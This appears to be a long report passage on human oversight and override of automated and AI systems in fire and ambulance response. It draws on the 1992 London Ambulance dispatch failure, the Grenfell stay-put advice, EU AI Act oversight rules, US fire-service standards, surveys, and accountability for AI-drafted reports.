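The increase from 12% to 25% for the empty reason could be due to chance, but the increases to 32% and 44% were statistically significant. The most persuasive message also gave no reason to prefer the robot's exit, because the crowd's exit was just as close. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

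In another series of simulations that Wagner describes, a robot apologised for getting lost or promised to do better. These messages restored trust more effectively just before the emergency decision than straight after the mistake, although they didn't make the robot any better at finding exits.

An explanation should make people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, so an overall rise in compliance can't show that it works. A message such as "Continue, both bedrooms at 40 °C, no detector at your doorway" lets a fire officer compare the system's evidence with the heat the crew feels, whereas "Continue, the route is safe" gives the officer nothing to check.

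Showing people how confident a system is has had little effect so far. The Swedish dispatchers followed high- and low-confidence advice almost equally often, and the colour-coded risk score in NASA's simulation produced no measurable change in performance. Officers may need training in how to respond to a low-confidence warning, such as by checking the doorway before going on. The ignored alerts in Copenhagen suggest that warnings also have to be right often enough to be worth heeding.

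Asking for the human judgement first could prevent the problem Wagner noticed in the burning office, where people looked at the robot and missed the exit sign. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), by contrast, participants had to wait for a robot's answer to each puzzle before giving their own, and nobody told them whether either answer was correct. A search found no test of the judgement-first order with emergency staff. It would be easy to use during routine progress reports, but there may be no time for it once the temperature starts to climb.

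The evidence on practice with a failing system is mixed. One bad round in the maze discouraged many people from using the robot, yet all 13 people who had watched the physical robot get lost still followed it during the emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A classroom demonstration of a failed detector may therefore do less to make a crew question the detector than a drill in which it fails while they are searching.

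Such a drill would also need rounds in which the system is right and the officer gets a misleading cue, such as a pocket of hot smoke that soon clears. An officer who had learned only to distrust the system would do well when it failed but would abandon people when it was right.

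## Inquiries into failures of automated dispatch and fixed policy

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service let its dispatch software decide which ambulance went to which patient, and removed most of the ways its staff had been able to correct it. Ambulances arrived so late that the service returned to partly manual operation the next afternoon.

At Grenfell Tower in 2017, the London Fire Brigade kept telling residents to stay in their flats for about an hour after it should have told them to leave. The brigade was following a standing rule rather than an AI, but its commanders had to decide, much as an officer with an automated system does, whether to keep following an instruction that is usually right.

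### What the London software had to know

Under the old method, staff wrote each emergency call on a paper form, and a conveyor belt carried the forms to a collection point. Someone there looked for duplicate calls and passed each form to the allocator for one of London's three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's location and activity, and a colleague telephoned the ambulance station or asked a radio operator to contact the crew.

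South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a plan to automate ambulance dispatch almost completely, which no other emergency service in the UK had tried. The software would track the ambulances, crews would report their status by pressing buttons on a cab terminal, and the computer would propose the most suitable vehicle. If that vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send it. Otherwise, a specialist allocator would decide.

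The design left little room for overrides. The inquiry noted that regularly second-guessing the system would impair its performance. When a crew took a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen, the computer produced an "exception message", which someone had to resolve by hand. A sensible override for one patient could therefore worsen the computer's choices for later patients.

In the months before the failure, the software sometimes missed the nearest available ambulance, and for a time the tracking system failed to identify every 53rd vehicle. Staff worked around such errors by updating vehicle records by hand and overriding the computer's choice when necessary. They could do this because they had paper copies of the calls, and because each division's allocator worked alongside a radio operator and a dispatcher.

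At 07:00 on 26 October, managers ended this arrangement. They rearranged the control room, withdrew the paper records, separated the allocators from the radio operators and merged the three divisions. Staff now had to use only the vehicles the computer proposed, so its recommendations became close to orders. The software still had 81 known faults, including two in a category the service defined as severe. The project had tested the components on dummy data, according to a government answer in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, but the inquiry found that nobody had tested the complete system.

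### How the errors multiplied

There were few calls early in the morning, and staff could cope. As calls increased, the computer had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles. Some radio signals didn't get through, and some crews pressed the status buttons in the wrong order or not at all. The computer sent several ambulances to one incident, or passed over a closer vehicle because that vehicle's record was wrong. With fewer vehicles recorded as free, it had to search further away, and the calculations took longer.

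The computer also put calls that crews had already dealt with back on the waiting list if it hadn't received the expected sequence of status reports. Unresolved exception messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the computer down. New lines appeared so quickly that older ones scrolled off the top of the screen, and staff could easily miss them. At one point somebody cleared the queue to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

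Patients and relatives rang back to ask where the ambulance was. The average time before anyone answered an emergency call peaked at around ten minutes.

The instruction that day was to keep radio speech to a minimum. More of the computer's messages then reached the vehicles, but without voice contact, nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate assignments. A manager who looked only at how many messages got through would have thought the system was improving.

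A control room can cope in one hour and fall behind in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 vehicle records become wrong every hour and staff can correct 40, so few wrong records remain at any time. If staff lose their paper and radio contact and can correct only 20, the number of wrong records grows by 10 an hour and reaches 100 after ten hours, about a third of the service's 305 emergency ambulances. In London it would have grown faster, because the errors frustrated crews and led to more calls and messages.

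The probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong can therefore rise during a shift even if the software doesn't change. Someone who judged the London computer by its performance at 07:00 would have trusted it far too much by the afternoon.

On 28 October, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances" for the breakdown, according to Hansard. The service's managers said that 26 and 27 October had been busier than normal. But the inquiry found that the service had carried fewer patients than the October average on both days, and that most of the extra calls were duplicates or came from people ringing back. It also concluded that the computer had not failed technically on those days. The system mostly did what its designers intended, but the design required nearly perfect information.

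### The return to paper

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to the partly manual method. They took calls on the computer and printed the details, then contacted the station nearest the incident to find the best vehicle. With extra call-takers on each shift, this worked reasonably well for about a week.

Shortly after 02:00 on 4 November, the computer slowed down and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time the service sent out a vehicle. The backup server did not take over because the supplier had never set it up to work with the printers that staff were using. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not lost any, then switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls come in at that hour, so the change caused little disruption.

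The failure of 26 October 1992 happened even though the staff still knew how to work by hand. They no longer had their tools or the colleagues who had worked beside them. After several years of full automation, they would have found it much harder to go back to paper. A fire department that lets software keep track of its crews would need to practise tracking them without it.

London Ambulance Service still has to plan for such failures. Its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) says that the service's contingency plans cover IT problems and often involve help from other ambulance services. An incident commander can't borrow staff quickly enough if a screen goes blank while crews are inside a building, so the commander needs an up-to-date handwritten list of the crew members inside.

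The inquiry recommended introducing a new computer system in stages rather than staying with paper, which was slow and relied on people's memories to spot duplicate calls. Human allocators would first get reliable information on where the vehicles were, and later get suggestions from the computer. Call-takers would be able to send a vehicle themselves only once everyone had total confidence in those suggestions.

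### The deaths that people blamed on the computer

Press reports suggested that the breakdown of 26 and 27 October might have led to 20 deaths. NUPE, a public employees' union, said that the untested computer had directly caused patients to die. The inquiry answered that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. It asked the media outlets that had reported the alleged deaths to make this clear.

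That does not rule out deaths caused by the delays, which are well documented, although their effect on individual patients is not. The inquiry's count began almost a year before the failure, so some of the 26 cases may have been unrelated to it, and the report came out only four months after the failure. Shortly before the report was published, The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown.

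### Grenfell Tower and the advice to stay put

The Grenfell fire began on 14 June 2017 in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor flat in west London, and killed 72 people. The brigade's usual advice for a fire in a tower block was that people in other flats should "stay put". The advice depends on the walls, floors and doors containing a fire in the flat where it started, which fire engineers call compartmentation. If they contain it, the other residents are usually safer at home than on the stairs.

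The Grenfell fire spread through the tower's combustible cladding. It reached the 23rd floor within 30 minutes, according to Good Morning America's *Inquiry finds that 'stay put' strategy failed in deadly London tower blaze*.

The table gives the main times. The times of the first call, the failure of the advice and the smoke on the stairs come from the fire engineer Barbara Lane's evidence to the public inquiry, as reported in Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*. The limits for withdrawing the advice are the inquiry's own findings, as summarised in Apps's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*. The position of the flames at 02:23 comes from the inquiry's Phase 1 report.

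| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:54 | First call to the fire brigade |
| 01:26 | The stay-put advice has "effectively failed", in Lane's view |
| 01:30 | Earliest time at which the brigade should have withdrawn it |
| 01:40 | The staircase is full of smoke |
| 01:50 | Latest time at which the brigade should have withdrawn it |
| 02:23 | The flames have moved from the east face onto the south face |
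| 02:47 | The brigade tells residents to try to leave |

The brigade changed its advice 57 to 77 minutes too late. The inquiry's starting point is four minutes later than Lane's, perhaps because commanders need time to recognise that a rule has failed.

The inquiry found that the spread of fire through the cladding should have made it obvious that compartmentation had failed, according to Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*. It also called the brigade's preparation for such fires "gravely inadequate". Inside Housing quotes the finding that people in the brigade were reluctant to believe a building could ever fail to comply with the building regulations. Commanders who didn't expect compartmentation to fail may have taken longer to recognise from the flames that it had.

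The incident commander at the scene of the Grenfell Tower fire had the authority to end the stay-put advice, and eventually did. But control-room staff were giving that advice to callers, who were describing the conditions inside. The commander could see the outside of the building but needed the control room to pass on what people were reporting from their flats. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry used these calls as evidence of both the conditions in the tower and the advice residents received.

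Waiting for better evidence also made leaving more dangerous. Witnesses described "boiling hot" temperatures in the lobbies and on the stairs from 01:59. In the threshold rule, smoke on the stairs raises *R*, the harm of ordering people out unnecessarily. It also lowers *F*, the extra harm of keeping them in when the advice has failed, because leaving is less safe. As fire spreads into more flats, *F* rises again. The inquiry concluded that an evacuation by 01:50 would probably have saved many more lives, but nobody can say exactly how many would have got down the stairs.

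### A rule that had nearly always worked

Dany Cotton, who led the brigade at the time, defended the stay-put advice. According to Newstalk's *Grenfell Tower fire report*, she said London had seen more than 5,000 high-rise fires in five years and that staying put had been right in virtually all of them.

Even if she was correct, a good record is not enough to decide what to do once flames are on the outside of the building. Suppose the rule fails in one fire out of 5,000, and flames climb the building in that fire and five others. When a commander sees flames climbing the building, *p* is one in six. Abandoning the rule then does less expected harm if *F* is more than five times *R*, which is plausible when hundreds of people live above the fire and can still use the stairs.

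Cotton's figure also doesn't show that staying put was better than leaving, because most fires in tower blocks may stay in one flat and harm few people elsewhere, whatever advice residents receive. And she was defending a brigade that the inquiry had criticised.

### When a British commander may depart from procedure

Until October 2025, national guidance gave commanders "operational discretion" to depart from procedure in rare or exceptional circumstances. The archived wording is in a document that London Fire Brigade (2024) released in reply to a freedom of information request.

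Under the guidance, three outcomes could justify such a departure: saving a life, taking decisive action to stop an incident escalating, and acting where doing nothing might lead other people to put themselves in danger. Withdrawing the stay-put advice at Grenfell would have qualified under at least the first. Commanders had to believe that the benefit justified the risk, depart from procedure no more than necessary, and return to it once they had achieved the objective. Fire services also needed a way for commanders to record their reasons, in more detail for more serious or complex incidents.

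On 22 October 2025, an NFCC committee approved a change request that removed the term from NFCC's guidance for incident command and for control rooms. NFCC's current guidance still lets commanders use "professional judgment" in situations that procedures don't explicitly cover, or where sticking to a procedure "may have a negative outcome".

This wording is in some ways more permissive, because it doesn't require the circumstances to be rare, list the outcomes that justify a departure or limit the departure to the minimum necessary. It also gives commanders less help in deciding whether a particular departure is acceptable. The effect of the removal will depend on how fire services train their commanders and review their decisions, although it looked like a move towards stricter rules.

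Commanders must still be able to justify what they did and what they chose not to do. Before acting, they should ask themselves the three questions that Cohen-Hatton and Honey taught commanders in their experiments. At a small incident, radio messages and notebook entries may be enough. Larger incidents need a formal log of each important decision, including decisions to take no action, with the reasons for it and the information available at the time.

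That last requirement would be useful with an automated system. If officers have to explain only their overrides, following the system is easier, even when the system is wrong. The harmful decision at Grenfell was to leave the advice in place, and a log of only departures from the rule would not have included it. However, according to the archived guidance, commanders who worry too much about accountability may avoid making a decision or pass it to somebody else.

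### Dispatch failures in 2025 and 2026

A brief search found one recent error by an AI call-handling system that both a news organisation and a named member of staff confirm, though there may well be others. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent nicknamed Lezle answers non-emergency calls. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* cites a report by local broadcaster K8 News that the agent told some callers who had been in car crashes to file a report online. Dispatcher Terra Summers said this happened soon after the system went live, and that the county always sends an officer to a crash.

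Lezle transfers a caller to a person when it recognises certain words, including "emergency", "breathing" and "fire". Someone who calmly reports an accident might use none of them. The agent had taken close to 5,000 calls, but the report doesn't give the number of crash callers misdirected or mention any resulting injuries. Dispatchers caught the mistake and reported it to administrators.

Human error delayed the response to an attack on a 99-year-old woman in Milwaukee. An answering-service employee called 911 twice about the attack, and the call-takers said they were working on it, but nobody sent help until the woman called 911 herself. The centre's director admitted the failure, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee 911 operators on leave after delayed response to home invasion*.

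The centre had recently installed new dispatch software and changed its staff's roles to go with it. Calls used to go straight to police or fire dispatchers, but now a general call-taker answers first and passes them on. With this extra step, each employee may assume that someone else is dealing with the call. But the centre had not yet interviewed the two call-takers, so it is too early to blame the new arrangement.

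Other recent stories involve no confirmed failure. By July 2026, the New Orleans district had already used AI to answer emergency calls for two years, mainly for car accidents, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). Headlines that month suggested that the city was only about to start. Poltorak (2026), in *911 gets an AI assist*, traces the confusion to a newspaper headline about something that wasn't really new.

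In Seattle, researchers and civil rights experts want the city to stop using AI prompts on medical calls until it evaluates them publicly. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI, reports no patient harmed by the prompts.

These systems should also be compared with what would happen without them. In Oakland, California, 40% of the people who called 911 in 2023 waited at least 40 seconds to get through, largely because there were too few dispatchers, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026). An AI agent that misdirects a few callers could still do less harm than unanswered calls, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare them.

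### Noticing sooner

An inquiry can reconstruct how a failure happened much better than it can estimate how often to expect one. London's ambulance service ran its fully automated system for less than two days, too short a time to give a failure rate, and several other British ambulance services were already using simpler dispatch computers successfully. The Grenfell inquiry examined one night, when a long-used rule failed. A fire department can't use either inquiry to estimate how often its own system will be wrong.

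The two cases call for different precautions. In London, staff could see that something was wrong but could no longer correct it. It would have helped to keep paper records and radio contact, and to agree in advance when to return to manual work. A fire department could, for example, switch when a set number of messages go unanswered, or when the system has not confirmed the positions of a set number of crews in the last few minutes.

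At Grenfell, the commander could have changed the stay-put advice at any time but recognised too late that its main assumption was false. The brigade needed to agree beforehand which signs should end the advice and to assign someone to watch for them; more radios or paper would not have solved the problem.

An automated system could attach such signs to its instructions. The crew in the opening example might receive "Continue the search while the hose team reports water on the fire; leave if the heat at the doorway keeps rising". The officer would then know what the instruction depends on and could act on the heat without having to prove the system wrong first. Giving the instruction a time limit of perhaps two minutes would also help, so that the crew did not keep following it after the radio had failed. Nobody has tested either idea with an automated commander, and a crew would need orders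 for what to do when the time runs out.

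## Laws, standards and surveys on who may override

If an order specifies when to stop following it, the crew already knows when they may leave. Most orders don't, so an officer who disagrees with one also has to know whether he or she has the authority to override it. European Union law gives a general answer, but the relevant part does not apply until December 2027. American rules were written on the assumption that a human is in command, and few of the fire departments in a 2025 survey had a formal policy on AI.

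### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch firefighters and other emergency services, or set the priority for dispatching them (Annex III, point 5(d)).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that analyses emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition as high-risk, even if it only assists the call-taker. The cardiac arrest software in the Copenhagen trial worked in much this way. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that keeping a person involved does not change the classification. The same rules therefore apply to a program that recommends sending a fire engine and one that sends it.

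The Act probably also covers software that assigns tasks to crews who have already arrived, but this is less clear, because dispatching usually means sending a crew to an incident and the guidelines don't address building fires. The closest example in the guidelines is a high-risk wildfire system that forecasts the fire and gives a "clear recommendation of staff allocation" to contain it. The Commission's reason is that such decisions affect life and health in critical situations, which is at least as true of decisions about crews inside a burning house.

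A system that only displays information can be exempt from the strict duties. The European Commission gives the example of an exempt display that shows an on-site commander where casualties are, using data from rescuers, drones and other sensors. A model of wildfire spread falls outside point 5(d) altogether if it isn't intended to decide when or where to send crews. The examples don't include a flashover forecast for crews at the scene, but such a forecast resembles the commander's display. A company might therefore avoid the duties by selling a forecast instead of a recommendation, even if commanders responded to both in the same way.

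Point 4(b) of the same annex could make other systems high-risk. It covers software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, which under the draft can include performance ratings. A program that chose the crew with the best search record might therefore be covered, though one that chose the nearest crew would not meet this description. Point 4(b) also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so a program that scored officers on their overrides could be high-risk too.

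The Commission published these examples in a draft on 19 May 2026, and neither the draft nor the final version will be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*), which include the rules on human oversight. Lawmakers moved the date because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

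Systems already on the market by the new date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which would include most fire services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

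- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For the hallway system, Article 14's power to reject a recommendation depends on who is "assigned to oversight". If the fire service assigns oversight to the commander outside, the article requires that the commander be able to reject the recommendation. It doesn't give the same power to the officer who receives it over the radio as an order. However, the Act allows EU countries to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. A firefighters' union could therefore negotiate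 a right to override for the officer leading each crew.

If the stop button removes the list of people inside the building, the system has not halted in a safe state. A fire commander would need a paper list to fall back on, as the London ambulance dispatchers did with printed calls.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the duty would be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual while the screen still showed a failed detector's last reading as if it were current.

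### American rules on command and dangerous air

US federal standards require every wildfire to have a human incident commander. *Incident Management and Response* (2023), from NIFC, the national centre that coordinates wildfire response, makes "a single individual" responsible for all activities at the incident. The commander must be qualified, put safety first, approve the action plan and deploy crews. Software could draft the plan under these standards, but a person would have to approve it.

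If a fire becomes too complex for the commander's qualifications, the commander must keep managing it within those limits until a replacement arrives. A department could write a similar rule for software. When a fire goes beyond the conditions in which the system has passed tests, the system would stop recommending tasks and a named person would take over.

For building fires, many departments use NFPA standards, which are binding only where a government or department adopts them. NFPA 1550, which combined several older standards in its 2024 edition, makes the incident commander responsible for the safety of everyone working at the incident.

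OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets a stricter rule for entering a building where the air is immediately dangerous to life or health. At least two firefighters must go in together, wearing breathing apparatus and staying in sight or voice contact, while at least two others wait outside. One of the two outside may have another job, but only if leaving it to attempt a rescue would not endanger anyone. A driver pumping water to the crew inside may not qualify.

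A scheduling program could easily apply the "two in, two out" rule, but it would also need the exception that allows firefighters to attempt an emergency rescue before the whole team has assembled. If a program tells the first crew to wait for the second engine and the officer can see a woman at a window, the rule allows the officer to go in, but whether to do so is still a matter of judgement.

### Refusing an unsafe order

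A federal regulation protects workers from punishment when they refuse a dangerous task in good faith. The protection applies only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time to remove it through the usual legal channels. The worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger, if possible. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980.

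This is weak support for an officer in a burning building. Firefighters accept some risk of death as part of the job, so a refusal would probably have to be based on a danger beyond the usual ones. OSHA's federal rules also don't cover state and local government employees, including most career firefighters. Only states that run their own approved safety programmes are required to cover them.

Wildland firefighters have a more practical procedure. Their pocket guide gives everyone the right and the obligation to report safety problems. Firefighters may turn down an assignment if it breaks safe practice, if conditions make it unsafe, if the equipment is defective or if they lack the qualifications. They should also suggest a safer way to do the work where possible. If the supervisor then gives the task to another crew, he or she must tell that crew that somebody turned it down and why.

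An automated system would need to do the same. Suppose one crew refuses to search a hallway because of the heat. If the software isn't given the reason, it would still list the search as unfinished and might assign it to the next available crew, who would then go in without knowing about the heat.

Guidance on AI itself is still general. Johnson and Marshall, in *AI can support the fire service — but only if safety leads*, recommend that departments look at UL 3115, an outline for assessing the safety of products that contain AI. It covers how people will use the product and where they need to oversee it, but it is not specific to firefighting. Both work for UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, so they have an interest in such assessments.

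### What the surveys found

The CPSE survey gives the best picture of what American fire chiefs do with AI, though it is small. CPSE, the Center for Public Safety Excellence, accredits fire departments. In July 2025 it surveyed chiefs and other leaders from accredited departments, along with people who hold its chief fire officer credential. FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights* gives these figures for the 156 respondents:

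| Use of AI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After-action reports | 24 | 15% |
| Predictive analytics and fire risk assessment | 20 | 13% |
| Fire simulations for training | 16 | 10% |
| Early wildfire detection | 13 | 8% |
| Incident command and strategy | 5 | 3% |
| Keeping track of crews at a fire | 3 | 2% |

More than two-thirds used AI to proofread and revise documents. About 47% planned to adopt it for operations, but most of them meant planning and data analysis, not decisions at the scene. The five who reported using it for incident command could have meant anything from planning software to a tool that recommends tasks.

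About 59% of respondents were comfortable with AI and 18% were uncomfortable. Alex Henderson, one of the researchers, suggests that the comfortable group may have been thinking of routine tools. He says people are more hesitant about using AI during an incident, so the 59% figure isn't evidence of support for an automated commander. Two chiefs said on FireRescue1's *CPSE Catalyst Podcast* that AI will never replace a commander's "gut feeling".

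Only 14% of respondents had a formal policy on AI, although 40% said their local authority gave them access to AI tools. CPSE's surveys are not meant to represent the whole fire service, according to ICMA's *CPSE Center for Innovation Strategic Scan 3*. Accredited departments have gone through an outside review of how they work, so the share with a policy may be even lower among departments that aren't accredited.

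A larger 2026 survey by Lexipol Media Group included more than 1,000 people in police, fire, ambulance, emergency management and dispatch work. Police1 reports that around 70% said their agency used AI in some way. More than 35% used it daily, nearly three times the share a year earlier, and 16% thought its greatest value was in communication between responders and incident command. Verizon Frontline, which sells communications services to emergency agencies, sponsored the survey. The published results don't separate firefighters from police and don't cover comfort with AI or policies on its use.

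PowerDMS, which sells policy-management software, surveyed 1,975 public safety workers and found that half of agencies had no policy on AI, according to the Elizabethton Star's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*. Of the respondents, 23% used AI in their daily work, well below Lexipol's figure. People who already use new technology may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the two surveys may have covered different mixes of occupations, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for fire crews.

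### Who gets the blame

If an officer follows a wrong recommendation and someone dies, several parties could be to blame. The developer may have trained the model badly, or the manufacturer may have put it in a device that hid its warnings. The department may have bought it without testing it, or told officers to obey it. The officer may have ignored obvious danger. Smith and Falkestein-Smith distinguish these roles and say that users need not be solely responsible for managing the risk.

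The officer is much easier to blame after a mistaken override, because the log records the correct recommendation, the time it arrived and the officer's decision to reject it. A court should consider what the officer knew at the time, but a reviewer who knows the hallway was safe may find the decision hard to understand. Liability also depends on local law, including any immunity for public employees. No automated commander is known to be in service, so there is little evidence of how courts would divide the blame.

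The AI Act could make this imbalance worse. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That seems to cover a death after an officer followed a wrong recommendation, but probably not a death after an officer rejected a correct one, because the system worked. If regulators collected only deaths that followed wrong recommendations, their records would make overriding look safer than it is, while the department's own log could make officers afraid to override.

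Blaming both mistakes equally would not solve the problem. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an officer who is punished for a mistaken override faces an extra penalty, *b*. Suppose the department adds a penalty, *c*, for following a wrong recommendation. The officer's threshold becomes

(*R* + *b*) / (*R* + *b* + *F* + *c*).

In the nearly empty house, *R* is 10 and *F* is 90 when the system recommends staying, so the threshold should be 10%. If the penalties *b* and *c* are both 20, the threshold rises to 21% and the officer is too slow to leave. When the system recommends leaving, *R* is 90 and *F* is 10, and the same penalties lower the threshold from 90% to 79%, so the officer is too quick to stay. Equal penalties push both thresholds towards 50%, and in this house both changes put the crew in more danger.

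To restore the 10% threshold, *c* would have to be 180, nine times *b*. No department could set penalties so precisely. A department would do better not to punish officers for decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, even if those decisions turn out badly.

Officers would also have to believe that the department would not punish them for overrides. Firehouse describes a department that put cameras and analytics on its vehicles to improve training. Within weeks, crews assumed that someone was reviewing every call for reasons to discipline them. The article advises departments to use AI data for coaching or for enforcement, but not both. If officers expect punishment for overrides, they may describe them as misheard messages, and the department will lose the information it needs to improve the system.

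### What an override record should contain

A useful record lets a reviewer compare what the system had with what the officer noticed. For the hallway, it might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, and when the officer heard it | "Continue the search", sent at 02:14:10, heard at 02:14:25 |
| Data behind it | Both bedrooms at 40 °C, readings five seconds old, no detector at the doorway |
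| What the officer noticed | Heat through the hood, still rising after the hose team reported water on the fire |
| What the officer did, and whom he or she told | Left by the stairs at 02:14:50 after warning the commander and the hose team |
| What was there | Fire in the wall behind the doorway |

The record should also include the software version and any standing rule the officer was following. The time at which the officer heard the recommendation distinguishes an override from a message that never arrived. The last row matters even when it shows that the officer was wrong, because a department that records only justified overrides will overestimate its officers' judgement. To estimate how well the cues work, the department also needs similar records for a sample of recommendations that officers followed.

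An officer can't write all this down in a burning hallway, but software can save the times and sensor readings automatically, and the officer can give an account soon after leaving. It would be better to take that account before the officer sees the system's log, because the log could change what he or she remembers.

### When AI writes the report

More respondents in the CPSE survey used AI for after-action reports than for command, so AI may affect the record of officers' decisions before it affects the decisions themselves. Varone, a lawyer and a deputy fire chief in Exeter, Rhode Island, explains why this matters in American courts in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* (2026).

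Courts usually restrict hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it describes. They can admit a fire report as a business record because someone with first-hand knowledge made it at or near the time, as part of the agency's regular work. If a witness has forgotten important details, a lawyer may be able to read an accurate earlier report into evidence. A witness who remembers the event but not the specifics can use a report to refresh their memory. All three uses are open to challenge if software wrote the report, because it may be a reconstruction instead of the officer's own recollection.

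The errors can also be hard to see. Firehouse describes an ambulance service whose software ticked boxes for breathing problems using only the dispatch information, before anyone had reached the patient. Medics began accepting the suggestions to save time. After six months, the medical director noticed that the records looked complete but no longer matched what was happening to patients.

The same could happen after the hallway override. The sensor data would show steady temperatures and an unexplained departure, so a program drafting the report from it might write that the crew left "as a precaution". If a tired officer approved that sentence, the report would omit the heat at the doorway. Anyone who later used such records to improve the system would not learn that it had missed the danger.

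Varone accepts some uses of AI in reports, such as correcting spelling or asking for a missing time or action, as long as the facts come from the person who was there. To test whether people check the drafts, Firehouse suggests inserting two or three obvious errors and seeing who notices. It mentions a developer who does this and finds that most users miss the errors. Departments should run this test only on practice reports, because real ones could become evidence.

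### A right to override and the means to use it

A written right to override protects officers from some consequences of using it but doesn't help them recognise when to use it. An officer in a hallway can't see the system's display and may have less than 30 seconds to decide. If department policy requires officers to call the commander before any override, a busy radio channel could prevent them from overriding when the need is most urgent.

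Article 26 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the 2026 amendment weakened the more general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

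Training matters most for newer officers. Johnson and Marshall warn that younger firefighters may be more comfortable with AI but have less experience to help them notice a wrong answer. In the CPSE survey, 70% of respondents did not plan to use AI in training. They could still train officers to question a command system, but realistic practice would be difficult without the system itself.

The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department* reports that 61% of police agencies had a person or committee in charge of AI, but fewer had defined what happens when its output is wrong. A fire department could check its own arrangements for handling wrong output by giving crews a wrong order during a search drill and timing how long they take to reject it. If most crews could not reject the order in time, the department should test the system as strictly as one that issues orders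 without human approval.
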